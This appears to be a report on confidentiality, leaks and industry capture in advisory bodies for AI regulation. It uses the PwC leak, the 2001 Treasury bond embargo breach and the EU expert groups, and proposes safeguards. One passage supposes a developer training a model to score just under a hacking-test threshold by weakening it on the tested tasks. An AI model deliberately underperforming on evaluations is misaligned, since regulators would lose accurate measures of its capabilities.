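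Since Parliament changed the law in 2024, the tax office and the Board may tell Treasury about suspected breaches of confidence. This would have let Treasury stop consulting Collins years earlier. The maximum penalty for a firm that promotes tax avoidance schemes also rose from about A$8 million to more than A$780 million, and the Board got more time to investigate. A firm that passes on a consultation paper but doesn't sell schemes would not face the larger fines. The government had already warned that it might exclude consultants from high-level talks on tax policy, according to *PwC leak leads to grumpy government warning to tax advisors*. Excluding them would prevent a repeat, but officials would also lose advisers who know how companies are likely to respond to a new rule.

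An AI safety institute could be in the same position as the tax office. If its testers discover that a developer has seen a confidential draft, the law should let them tell whoever runs the consultation.

### Eight minutes in the bond market

The US Treasury announces its borrowing plans four times a year. At a briefing on 31 October 2001, officials said that the government would stop selling 30-year bonds. The briefing ended at about 9:25 a.m., but the news was embargoed until 10:00. Officials repeated the embargo three times.

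Peter Davis, a consultant with Wall Street clients, was at the briefing. Treasury had let him attend for years because he promised to respect the embargo. He advertised "the first call on investment issues", and Goldman Sachs paid him $1,500 a month. *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2003), the SEC's settlement order, says that in July 2001 Davis agreed with a Goldman economist, John Youngdahl, to pass on embargoed news. Davis had already done so in August, before the briefing.

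| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:28 | Davis starts phoning his clients |
| 9:35 | Davis reaches Youngdahl, who tells Goldman's bond traders |
| 9:35 to 9:43 | The traders buy $84 million of 30-year bonds, and bond futures as well |
| 9:43 | Treasury posts the announcement on its website by mistake, 17 minutes early |

The price of the 30-year bond then had its largest one-day rise since 1987. Goldman made about $3.9 million, and fund managers at another of Davis's clients, Massachusetts Financial Services, made about $3.1 million. Goldman settled for more than $9.3 million without admitting or denying the findings. Davis gave up his fees and paid a $120,000 penalty, according to the SEC (2003). Youngdahl pleaded guilty to securities fraud and agreed to a $240,000 penalty (SEC's *Former Goldman Economist Youngdahl Agrees to Fraud Injunction and $240,000 Penalty* (2003)).

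Goldman had written rules on confidential information, but they did not mention paid consultants. Treasury also made mistakes. It admitted someone whose business was selling early news and relied only on his promise of confidentiality. The Associated Press (2001) reported that a spokeswoman called the early website posting a "careless mistake".

### How Treasury handles its own advisers

Goldman also had a seat on the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, which advises Treasury on managing its debt. The bank's delegate supervised the same traders, and the law barred him from discussing the borrowing plans with them before the announcement. The traders knew this, which is one reason they understood that Davis's news was confidential. The restriction did not stop the news from reaching them through a consultant. A committee member may also have heard it early. PLANSPONSOR cites a report that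 Treasury's internal review found one who had.

The committee still exists and has about 15 to 20 members, mostly senior people from banks and large investors. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee Members* lists employers such as Citigroup, JPMorgan, PIMCO and Vanguard. They stand to gain directly from knowing what the government will sell, so Congress set special rules for them in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-202* (1993):

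- Members may discuss what they hear in a closed session only with Treasury staff and with other members who were there. The ban lasts until Treasury announces its plan or, for other subjects, publishes the minutes.
- Treasury must permanently remove a member who breaks this rule, and nobody else from that member's firm may serve for five years.
- Treasury must publish detailed minutes within three business days.
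- Officials may not accept gifts or expenses in connection with a meeting.

The U.S. Treasury closes the meetings of its Borrowing Advisory Committee because it wants frank advice and because early disclosure could set off speculation, according to its notice *Debt Management Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The minutes for 5 May 2026 name the officials present, record that all but one of the committee's members attended, and reproduce Treasury's questions (U.S. Treasury, *Minutes of the Meeting of the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee*, 2026). In 2019, Bloomberg's *The Treasury's Secretive Bond Whisperers Are More Crucial Than Ever* reported that Treasury collected members' phones before the meeting and released its plan the next day.

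The timing probably protects the information as much as the promises do. Members have to keep quiet for about a day, not for months as Collins did. They also give their advice before Treasury makes its final decision, so a member who talked could reveal the committee's recommendation but not necessarily the government's decision.

The 1993 rules forbid members from disclosing confidential information but leave trading on it to general securities law. A ban on telling colleagues does little when the member makes the trading decisions, and the committee's chair until this summer ran a trading business at Citigroup. Members also held a private dinner the day before each meeting, which the AI council's competition protocol would not allow without an official present. Bloomberg found that investigations of members for insider trading were rare, but one former Treasury official wanted to abolish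 the committee because of the risk of leaks.

### What an AI adviser could learn early

AI regulators may have to keep some plans secret for much longer than a day.

| Plan | Who could profit from early knowledge | When secrecy can end |
|---|---|---|
| The test score above which a rule applies | A developer that can keep its next model just below it | When the draft goes out for comment |
| The date a rule starts | A developer that can launch before it, or a consultant with clients to win | When officials announce the date |
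| A restriction on one model | Rivals and traders | When the order takes effect |
| An inspection or investigation | The company concerned, which could tidy its files | When inspectors arrive |

Suppose B's delegate learns in March that the sixty-day rule will cover any model that scores 70 or more on a hacking test. B can train its summer model to score 69, perhaps by making it worse at the particular tasks in the test. F finds out in June, when its own model is nearly finished and scores 72.

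Investors would also pay for news of the regulator's plans. Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, and the same risk would apply to any other developer that lists its shares. Suppose someone learns that the regulator will hold back A's new model, and bets $2 million that A's shares will fall. If they drop 5% on the announcement, the bet earns $100,000. The same person could buy shares in A's rivals, or bet against the company that supplies A's chips. Advisers who would never sell a secret to a competitor might still mention it to a friend who invests.

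### Showing a draft to some companies

In July 2026 the White House was drafting a voluntary framework for testing AI models before release. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a 27 July report in The Information that officials had shared the draft with frontier developers, which were sending back comments. The public had not seen a draft by the end of the month.

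Officials had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the plan even earlier, on 19 May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). President Trump signed the order that created the framework two weeks later. By early August the framework was complete, and the White House said it would not publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

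This was a deliberate preview rather than a leak, because the White House decided who should see the draft. The difference matters for assigning blame, since a company does nothing wrong by reading what officials send it. It matters less to F, which is at the same disadvantage either way.

Officials had good reason to consult the developers early. The framework sets the terms on which companies hand over unreleased models, including confidentiality and protection against theft, and officials needed to know whether companies would accept those terms. The order also classifies the threshold that determines which models it covers, possibly for security reasons. Neither point explains why the rest of the finished text should stay private. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official gives only a weak reason, that being unclassified does not mean "we are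 going to broadcast them to everyone".

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. A company at the briefings can ask officials what they mean while it is still designing a model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports disagreement about the effect of excluding open models from the framework. Some think the exclusion helps companies that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Outsiders cannot settle the argument without reading the text, and a coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

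Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the private briefings and then talked to journalists. Those disclosures were closer to real leaks, and they probably did more good than harm. Officials who keep a finished rule secret should expect such leaks and will find it hard to argue that the leaks are wrong.

To make a preview of a draft rule fairer, a regulator should announce it, name the recipients and set a closing date. Every company the rule might cover and at least one outside critic should get the draft on the same day. After the closing date, the regulator should publish the draft and the comments. Dangerous material, such as the details of a hacking test, can go in a separate annex. The EU's drafters gave developers extra meetings, but they published three drafts of the Code along the way.

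### Safeguards for official information

The regulator should first keep a list of who receives each document. Both the member and the member's employer should sign the confidentiality terms, and the employer should keep its own register, because PwC's legal staff could not enforce a promise they did not know about. Several PwC partners forwarded confidential papers to colleagues, apparently just to get their comments. Members would have less reason to do this if the regulator could add a colleague to the list within a few hours. People on the list can still leak, as Collins did.

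The terms should then say what recipients may not do with the information inside their company. A developer's delegate should not brief product teams on it or use it in launch plans, and a consultant should not advise clients on the subject until the regulator publishes its plans. Every document should state these terms on its first page. Confidentiality requirements varied so much between the Australian consultations that PwC sometimes could not tell afterwards whether any had applied, and McNab said he had trusted that whatever colleagues sent him complied with their agreements (The Mandarin's *TPB rejected PwC partner’s offer to surrender tax registration*).

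Banning engineers from using confidential information cannot make them forget that the threshold is 70. Officials can avoid this problem by asking developers about several options, say 60, 70 and 80, without saying which one they prefer. They can discuss the final choice with independent experts.

Officials can trace a leaked document more easily if each member's copy is worded slightly differently. If four sentences in a draft can each be worded in two ways, there are sixteen possible versions, enough to give each of the fifteen members a different one. Members who know this will hesitate before forwarding the file. But two members who compare their copies can find the differences, and anyone can retype or summarise the text. Marked copies would not have stopped Davis, because he used a telephone. A match also doesn't prove that the member leaked the document, because someone may have stolen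 that member's copy.

Trading restrictions should cover members and their households for as long as the member serves, and apply to shares in developers and their main suppliers of chips and computing. A ban imposed only when news is coming would itself hint at that news. An expert who owns such shares could sell them before joining or hold them until after leaving. A member's employer is harder to restrict, because a large technology company buys and sells shares, including its own, for many reasons. The regulator can at least require the employer to keep the information from staff who make trading decisions.

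The law may not cover every leak. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a consultant had passed a health agency's unpublished plans for payment rates to a hedge fund. An American appeals court held that such plans were not the government's "property" under the fraud laws that prosecutors had used, and overturned the convictions that depended on treating them as property. The SEC used different laws against Davis and Goldman, but an American regulator should still get members to accept a duty of confidence in writing rather than rely on prosecutors. European law on market abuse is broader, and generally forbids trading by anyone who knows or ought to know that they have inside information.

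When the decision is ready, the regulator should release it to everyone at the same moment, preferably when stock markets are closed. This removes the need for an embargo like the one that gave Davis more than half an hour to make calls in 2001. One person should control publication, and someone else should check that nothing has gone online early. If a plan leaks beforehand, it is usually best to publish it immediately, so that everyone has what a few people already know. If the leaked plan is for an inspection, officials would instead have to bring the inspection forward or postpone it.

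Finally, the penalties have to reach the employer, which usually gets most of the benefit. Goldman paid about 2.4 times what it had made. If money were the only consideration, a penalty of that size would deter a firm only if it thought its chance of getting caught was above roughly 42%. PwC's leak took almost eight years to become public, so firms may reasonably guess that the chance is lower. Losing a seat is a useful additional penalty, as in the bond committee's five-year ban.

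With five frontier developers, however, a five-year ban would deprive the regulator of a fifth of its best-informed advisers, and the company would know that officials were reluctant to impose it. Shorter bans are more credible. The council could suspend a developer from all confidential consultations for one year, publish the reason, and charge a fine based on the company's revenue. The developer would still have to submit its models for testing and answer formal requests for information. A company that reports its own breach within a few days could get a shorter suspension.

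The penalties should not apply to people who report wrongdoing. If a member sees officials weakening the sixty-day rule in return for a favour, telling the legislature, an ombudsman or the police should never count as a leak. The confidentiality terms should say so plainly, because otherwise the threat of heavy penalties may deter members from speaking.

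## Publishing records and checking for capture and leaks

Secrecy can protect a company's test results or hide a favour to the company, and outsiders can tell which only if the regulator eventually publishes the record. Most of what an advisory body produces is safe to publish within days. For the rest, the regulator should set a date or an event after which it will publish the material.

### What to publish, and when

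| When | What the regulator publishes |
|---|---|
| Before the first meeting | The members, whom each one speaks for, their interests, and the body's written purpose and end date |
| Two weeks before each meeting | The agenda and every paper that is not confidential |
| Within ten working days after it | Minutes, recusals, and a list of withheld papers with the reasons |
| With each piece of advice | The votes and the dissents |
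| When a draft rule goes out for comment | The draft that officials started from, and what each member asked them to change |
| With the final rule | The reasons for accepting or rejecting the advice |
| When the danger or the commercial risk has passed | Test results, old launch dates and the closed parts of the minutes |
| Never | Instructions for an attack, source code and the names of whistleblowers |

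Ten working days is generous, since the US Treasury must by law publish the minutes of its bond committee within three business days. Members' requests can't be published until the draft is, because they can reveal the regulator's plans. If B writes in March that a threshold of 70 is too low, anyone who reads the letter learns that officials are considering 70.

Minutes are of little use without names. Company delegates speak for their employers, so the council's minutes should record that A asked for ten days of testing and that C agreed. But a funder might punish an independent expert for a remark in a debate, so the minutes could give experts' arguments without names and name the experts only when recording votes.

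### The American duty to meet in public

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, committee meetings are open to the public by default, and anyone may submit a written statement. The agency normally announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public can read its reports, working papers and drafts unless an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies.

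To close a meeting, the head of the agency must give written reasons based on a ground in the Government in the Sunshine Act, a 1976 open-government law. The grounds include national security, trade secrets and information whose early release would frustrate a planned agency action. Financial agencies can also close a meeting to prevent speculation. A committee that closes meetings must still publish a summary of its work at least once a year.

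These grounds would let the council close a meeting to hear about A's failed test, but not to hold a general debate on sixty days of testing. The ground about frustrating the agency's plans is the easiest to abuse, because almost any unfinished rule could seem to fit it. Officials who use it should have to explain what would go wrong if the public heard the discussion.

### The EU's register of expert groups

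Meetings of the European Commission's expert groups are closed by default. Under the Commission's 2016 decision *establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups*, a group can deliberate in public only if a majority of its members vote for it and the department in charge agrees.

Each group has an entry in a public register, where the department must by default post or link to agendas, minutes and participants' submissions. The register also includes declarations of interest from members who serve in a personal capacity. Entries for companies and associations link to their profiles in the EU's list of lobbyists, and a company suspended from that list cannot attend meetings or receive papers.

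Few groups choose to meet in public. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information* that there were about 660 groups and 460 subgroups. They had held 178 public meetings since December 2017, or about one for every six groups and subgroups in seven years. The Commission argued that experts need mutual trust to speak freely. It also denied holding any "closed door meetings", because its departments may choose which types of member to invite. A department could therefore invite only companies and not count the meeting as closed, so anyone checking for capture should read the attendance lists.

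The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups*, from February 2025, identified several gaps. The rules require "timely" publication but set no deadline. Departments do not have to reveal that they have withheld a document. Users need to know a group's name and the meeting date to find a document in the register. The Ombudsman suggested deadlines, better search, a list of withheld documents in the minutes, and a check on a random sample of the reasons for withholding them. If one in ten withheld documents should have been public, checking only twenty at random would find at least one of them about 88% of the time.

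When a group closes, its minutes stay in the register for another five years, but its members' declarations of interest do not. A researcher who later studies the group can read its advice but can't look up who was paying the advisers. None of the Ombudsman's suggestions deals with this problem.

Dissents can also go unrecorded. A member who votes against an opinion or abstains may attach their reasons to it, but only when there is a vote, and the groups normally decide by consensus. The AI council should let any member attach a dissent to any advice.

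The Commission does not generally explain to expert groups how it used their advice, on the grounds that the advice is collective and never binding. For public consultations, by contrast, it aims to publish a factual summary within eight weeks and later a fuller report on how it used the responses. American law is stricter for committees that advise the president. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what the government proposes to do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing.

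An AI regulator should answer its own advisory body in the same way, but faster. Written reasons are the best evidence that officials understood the advice. If officials cut testing from sixty days to ten and can give no reason beyond A's claim, readers will see that nobody checked it.

### What the AI bodies publish

The AI bodies publish a good deal about who their members are and much less about what those members want. The table shows the position in early December 2026:

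| Body | What the public can read | What is missing or hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| EU Advisory Forum | Members, terms of reference and meeting summaries, with a yearly report to come | Which members argued for what |
| EU Scientific Panel | Members, biographies and declarations of interest | What the panel concluded in its special meeting on loss of control |
| EU Signatory Taskforce | High-level summaries | Each company's position |
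| US Super Intelligence Force | Its members and the deadlines it has agreed with companies | Minutes of its talks with companies |

The Commission published its account of the Forum's November meeting within four days. It names the topics and the new co-chairs but leaves out the discussion groups' conclusions on AI companions and AI agents. Without those conclusions, someone checking a year later whether industry had influenced the Commission's policy on AI agents would have nothing to compare the policy with.

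The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page covers the October special meeting in one sentence. Details of how models escaped control could help an attacker, so a short account is reasonable for now. The Commission could still publish the questions it asked the panel and a date for reviewing whether the details should stay secret.

### Complaints about the Forum's delay

Applications to join the Advisory Forum closed in September 2025. On 29 April 2026 ECNL (2026) and 34 other organisations and researchers wrote to the head of the AI Office to complain that they still had no results, no date for a first meeting and no adequate answer to their questions. They argued that without the Forum, officials in the AI Office and the AI Board settled most of the details among themselves, and that only groups with good contacts in Brussels could take part.

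The letter added that civil society groups have to find money and staff time in advance, so they need predictable dates.

In *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi also objected that the Commission had in the meantime discussed the AI Omnibus in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives.

There is no public sign of a written reply to the April letter. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the Forum's members on 1 June, 33 days after the letter, but it does not show whether the letter hurried the decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, one of the letter's signatories, now supplies the Forum's non-commercial co-chair. The Commission has shown that it was willing to appoint its critics, but it could easily have published a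 timetable in September 2025.

### Complaints about closed talks in Washington

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials are settling American AI policy in private meetings. Her strongest example is Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who attended the signing of the White House accord on 29 September. The next morning he revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Days later President Trump appointed him to the Super Intelligence Force, which deals with the same companies.

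Austin's article is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that anyone traded leniency for cooperation. But without minutes, an honest official could not disprove that suspicion either. The White House did release the text of the accord, though it withheld its framework for testing models.

A lawsuit is testing how far an agency can rely on closed advice. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Meridian, a panel that will recommend weapons and technologies for future wars. Its announced members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Public Citizen and Project on Government Oversight argue in their *Complaint* (2026) that the panel had met at least twice by early November without the charter, open meetings and balanced membership that the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires.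 They want the court to halt the panel's work and stop the Pentagon from acting on its advice until it complies. The groups also object that nobody on the panel represents concerns about the public risks of relying on AI in war. *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026) describes the objection to defence executives shaping the Pentagon's priorities.

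The Pentagon's position comes second-hand, from Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), he accuses the department of presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", which could help take it outside the Act. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument, since Hegseth commissioned the panel, chose its task and set its deadline. But the panel's report is due on 28 January 2027, and unless the court moves quickly, the Pentagon will have the advice before a judge decides whether the panel was lawful.

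### What studies of influence have found

Public records let researchers compare what companies asked for with what they got. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, did this with almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found less bias towards business.

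The result shows that opening a process to everyone does not give everyone equal influence. It does not show capture in the strict sense, because business comments may have contained better information and agencies may change a rule for reasons that no one raised in a comment.

Business also did better at a later and less visible stage, when the White House reviews rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* says the researchers used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text of each rule before and after the review. Software can do this for a thousand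 rules, but counting changed words does not show whether a rule became weaker, since replacing "sixty" with "ten" changes only one word.

Dwidar and Thomas (2024) analysed about 2,000 comments on American rules and found that groups did better when they employed former agency officials as lobbyists. A regulator that logs members' requests should therefore also record which members employ its former staff.

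These studies are about comments and lobbying. The clearest figures on advisory committees themselves come from the FDA. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in the *Milbank Quarterly*, compared its committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. The FDA went against 22% of them, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers. An AI regulator could publish the same two figures every year. If it almost never disagrees with its advisers, the advice may be good, officials may have already made up their minds, or they may be unable to judge what they are told. Telling these explanations apart requires the drafts and the written reasons.

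### Counting requests on the council

Suppose the council has finished its work on the sixty-day rule, and a reviewer wants to know whether the five developers had too much influence. The reviewer needs the draft as it stood before any member saw it, every request for a change, and the final rule. Two people should then decide separately whether the final text grants each request. They should not know who made the request, because they might otherwise be quicker to conclude that a company had influenced a change.

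The developers made 40 requests and won 24 of them (60%). The public-interest members also made 40 and won 13 (33%). A newspaper could fairly report that industry got its way almost twice as often. But many requests ask for something nobody minds, such as a clearer definition or a corrected unit. The reviewer therefore separates the requests that another member opposed from the rest:

| | Developers | Public-interest members |
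|---|---|---|
| Contested requests | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Uncontested requests | 22 of 30 (73%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| All requests | 24 of 40 (60%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |

Developers and public-interest members won equally often when somebody objected to their requests, and about equally often when nobody did. The developers' overall rate is higher because three-quarters of their requests were uncontested, compared with a quarter of the public-interest members' requests. The gap in overall rates therefore does not prove capture.

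Equal rates do not disprove capture either. The developers' ten contested requests are too few to support a firm conclusion. Their long-run rate might plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and the public-interest members' rate from about 8% to 39%. If the developers had won one more request, their rate would have been 30%.

The requests also differ in importance. One of the developers' two successful requests might be the cut from sixty days to ten, while the public-interest members' six might all concern the layout of a reporting form. The reviewer should ask outside specialists to rate how much each request would change the protection the rule gives, again without showing them who made it.

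A request can also be uncontested because nobody had time to read it. The public-interest members might share one engineer, while the developers have dozens. Suppose an outside specialist reviews the developers' 30 uncontested requests and finds eight that quietly weakened the test, all of which officials accepted. Those eight should be counted as contested, because someone would have objected if they had understood the requests. The developers would then have won 10 of 18 contested requests, or 56%, against 20% for the other side.

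Counting requests misses some influence. If A had persuaded officials before the first draft that the rule should cover only models on sale, the council might never discuss the models that companies use internally. To look for missing issues, the reviewer can list what outsiders raised in public comments, what other countries' rules cover, and what recent incidents involved, then check which topics never reached the agenda. The same file should include notes of the meetings officials held before the first draft.

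Companies that know about the count can manipulate it. They could submit twenty extreme requests that they expect to lose, which would lower their success rate and make the regulator look tough. A 20% success rate for each side is not a target either. If the developers had good test records behind eight of their ten contested requests, officials should have granted more than two. The reviewer should read the evidence and the regulator's reasons for each contested request, and use the count mainly to decide where to read most closely.

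### Tracing a leak

The Commission's rules for expert groups bind members to professional secrecy and allow "all appropriate measures" against anyone who breaks it, but they do not set out how to find the person. A regulator needs a plan before the first leak, because records disappear and memories fade. Four signs are worth watching for, and each can have an innocent cause:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
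|---|---|---|
| A company's letter quotes wording from an unpublished draft | An official read the passage aloud at a meeting | Compare it with the marked copies and the minutes |
| Someone opens a file they have no reason to read | They were covering for a colleague | Ask their manager, and see what else they opened that day |
| Trading in A's shares jumps before an announcement | The whole market moved | Compare A with similar companies, and look at earlier announcements |
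| B, C and D all bring their launches forward | A new chip became available | See whether F, which has no seat, did the same |

Marked drafts work only if members receive them in a form the regulator can trace. Members should read the most sensitive papers on a website that logs every visit, not as email attachments. If only nine people may see A's test results and the log contains a tenth name, officials can start their investigation with that person. But the log shows only who opened the file, and someone who never opened it could have heard about it in conversation. Officials should not plant false facts to catch a leaker, such as a different fake threshold in each copy, because an honest company might spend money preparing for the wrong one.

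One day of unusual trading is weak evidence of a leak. If officials call trading unusual when it is among the busiest 5% of days, they should expect it by chance on the day before about one in twenty announcements. The probability of it happening by chance before four or more of the twenty is under 2%, which is low enough to justify asking the securities regulator who was buying and selling. The advisory body's staff cannot get those trading records and should not question suspected traders themselves.

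When several developers change course together, the change is harder to interpret because they all follow the same news. F is a useful comparison because it has only public information. If B, C and D redesign their models to score just under 70 while F does not, they may have learned the threshold early, or their lawyers may have been better at guessing it. If they seem to have coordinated, the competition authority should take over.

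When officials suspect a leak, they should work in this order:

1. On the same day, copy the logs, messages and marked drafts before asking anyone questions.
2. Find out when the information first became public. If a newspaper or another government published it earlier, there may have been no leak.
3. List everyone who could have known, including officials, computer staff and contractors. Regulators are tempted to start with the companies, although their own office may be the source.
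4. Match the list against the logs and the marked copies, then interview people separately.
5. Tell anyone the leak has harmed, and publish a short account once it cannot make the damage worse.

The person in charge of a leak investigation should be someone who never had access to the document. If the source is a whistleblower who went to the legislature or the police, the investigation should stop. The regulator should also set a deadline, perhaps six months, for finishing the investigation or explaining the delay, given that the PwC leak took almost eight years to become public.

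### Who reviews the body, and when it should end

The General Services Administration, which oversees American advisory committees, must review each one every year and consider whether to merge or abolish it, in addition to the two-year expiry rule. The EU's rules are looser. The Commission can create an expert group with no end date. If a group stops work, the department that runs it has up to twelve months to decide, with the Commission's central secretariat, whether to close it. The AI Act itself establishes the Forum and the Scientific Panel, so only a change in the law could abolish them.

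In both systems, people inside the government that wanted the advice do much of the checking. The council would be better checked by a short yearly report from the regulator and an outside review every two years, a few months before the council is due to expire. The yearly report would cover attendance by type of member, closed sessions, recusals, waivers, rejected advice and suspected leaks. A national audit office could carry out the review, since auditors, unlike academics, have the legal power to see confidential files. The American audit office used this power to count the FDA's unpublished appearance authorisations. The companies should neither pay for the review nor help to choose the reviewer.

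The council should end automatically unless the responsible minister publishes reasons for keeping it. Those reasons will be weak if any of these is true:

- The rule is finished, and the regulator's own testers can now answer the questions that remain.
- The regulator adopts almost everything the council recommends and cannot explain why, or ignores almost everything.
- There are too few members without ties to the developers to hold a valid vote.
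- Developers give the council arguments but keep refusing to provide data.
- Leaks have continued after officials tightened the rules.

If there is good evidence that members have used meetings to fix prices or coordinate launches, the regulator should suspend the council at once, without waiting for the review.

A government may also want to abolish a body because its advice is unwelcome. A new government can close one quickly, as the end of the American board of AI chief executives shows. A minister who closes the council early should have to publish the reasons, and the members should have the right to issue a final report. The council's records, including declarations of interest, should stay public for at least ten years. Members would still have to keep each secret until the regulator publishes it.
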